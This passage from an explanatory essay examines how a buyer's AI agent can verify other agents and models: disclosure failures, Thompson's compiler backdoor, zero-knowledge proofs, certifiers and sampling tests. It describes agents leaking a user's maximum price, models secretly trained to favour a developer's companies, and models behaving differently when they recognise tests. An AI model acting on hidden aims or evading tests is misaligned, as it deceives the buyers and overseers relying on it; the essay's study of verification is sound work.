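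The agents over-disclosed most when nobody seemed hostile. Over-disclosure averaged 41% for emergencies and requests outside the agent's normal work, but 20% when someone was openly impersonating another person. A valid credential could also make an agent feel safer than it is. Alice's agent can use the credential to check who owns the selling agent, but that gives it no reason to mention that she would pay up to $128.

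### Where the trust goes

Every check relies on something that Alice hasn't checked. The computer scientist Ken Thompson gave the classic example in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". A compiler is a program that turns the code people write into code a computer can run. Thompson described how to hide a secret password in a computer's login program:

1. Change the compiler so that it adds the password whenever it compiles the login program.
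2. Change it again so that it adds both changes whenever it compiles a new copy of itself.
3. Compile this version once, then delete both changes from its written code.

The code of the login program and the compiler no longer contains either change, but the compiler already on the computer puts both back each time it compiles them, so even careful reading of the code will never reveal them.

Alice's agent faces the same difficulty when it compares a chip's signature with published code, because whoever compiled that code could have altered the result. It also relies on the chip maker to protect the signing keys and on the credential's issuer to investigate before signing. Mathematical proofs remove the need to trust the chip maker, but they still depend on software. According to Solberg, Anthropic's researchers proved the FlashProve protocol correct in the proof-checking language Lean, but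 only tested the programs that run it.

Whoever writes the specification decides what a valid proof means. Solberg's system can't prove a language model's usual calculations, because their results vary slightly with the hardware and software, so it proves a version that uses only whole numbers. In one test, this version's most likely next token matched the original model's only 86% of the time, although two similar models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A seller could prove that it had run the whole-number version while Alice assumed that this version was exactly as accurate as the original.

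The usual reply is that the trust Alice still needs can be much easier to justify. Suppose her evidence depends on a compiler, a chip maker, an issuer and a specification writer, and she is 98% sure of each. If their failures are independent, there is a 92% chance that all four are sound. Even if the seller uses the small model whenever one of them fails, she gains about $114 on average. Without the evidence, she was 60% sure of the seller and expected to lose $35.

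Many buyers can also share the work of checking these four parties, as Alice could with a regulator. If a million-dollar inspection of a chip covers 100 million purchases, it adds one cent to each. In 2005, the computer scientist David Wheeler showed how to check a compiler for Thompson's trick by compiling its code with a second, unrelated compiler and comparing the results.

Mittal applies similar reasoning to people who certify agents. A certifier should publish the test, the random seed and a full record, so that anyone can repeat it. Public logs would make false certificates easier to catch, as they already do for the certificates that identify websites. Certifiers could put down deposits, and buyers could compare certifiers' predictions with what happened. A buyer who trusted no certifier could still test sellers directly, though this would cost more.

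Mittal concedes that a certifier and a seller can profit from colluding until buyers notice, and that a certifier can choose a flattering test and report the result accurately. A corrupt seller harms its own customers, but a thief with a chip maker's signing key could deceive everyone who relies on that chip, and the key becomes more valuable to thieves as more people rely on it.

### Which model ran, and what it is trying to do

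Proof of which model ran does solve the problem Alice had with Ben's decoy. She can test a copy of the program and then demand proof that the same program did the work. If the seller keeps the model's weights secret, she can't test a copy herself and has to rely on someone who can. Zero-knowledge proofs therefore make it easier for her to trust what a secret model did, but they don't help her find out what else it might do.

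A fingerprint identifies a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, but doesn't reveal its aims. If someone has trained the large model to praise companies that its developer owns, the seller can still honestly prove that this model read every page. A better proof system would make Alice more certain that this model produced the answer, but wouldn't show her that the model is biased. Reading the weights wouldn't reliably show her either, because nobody can yet reliably infer a model's aims from them.

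Knowing how a developer trained the model might help. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends zero-knowledge proofs to training. For models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, proving training on 512 tokens took 16 to 131 seconds. Such a proof could show that a developer had followed a stated recipe. But models have often learned things their developers didn't expect, so even a complete and honest recipe leaves the model's aims uncertain.

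Tests give Alice some evidence about behaviour, provided the model doesn't recognise them as tests. If it misbehaved on one page in 1,000, a test of 3,000 randomly chosen pages would have a 5% chance of finding no misbehaviour. After a clean test of that size, she can be fairly confident that the rate on similar pages is below one in 1,000. The test gives her little evidence about how the model would handle a merger contract in another language, or whether it misreads accounts only when a particular company's name appears. Proofs have the same limit, since each covers a single prompt and can't show how the model would have replied to another.

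Updates raise the problem again, because a seller can put a new model behind the same name, credential and record over a weekend. A fingerprint of the weights reveals the change, since altering a single number produces a different fingerprint. But it doesn't show whether the update corrected a formatting error or changed how the model treats buyers. Mittal would cancel the old evidence and require new tests whenever the version changes. If testing costs $50 per update, a seller that updates every week and does 20 jobs a week spends $2.50 per job on testing, out of a profit of $6. Exempting minor updates would save most of that money, but Alice would then have to trust whoever decides which updates are minor.
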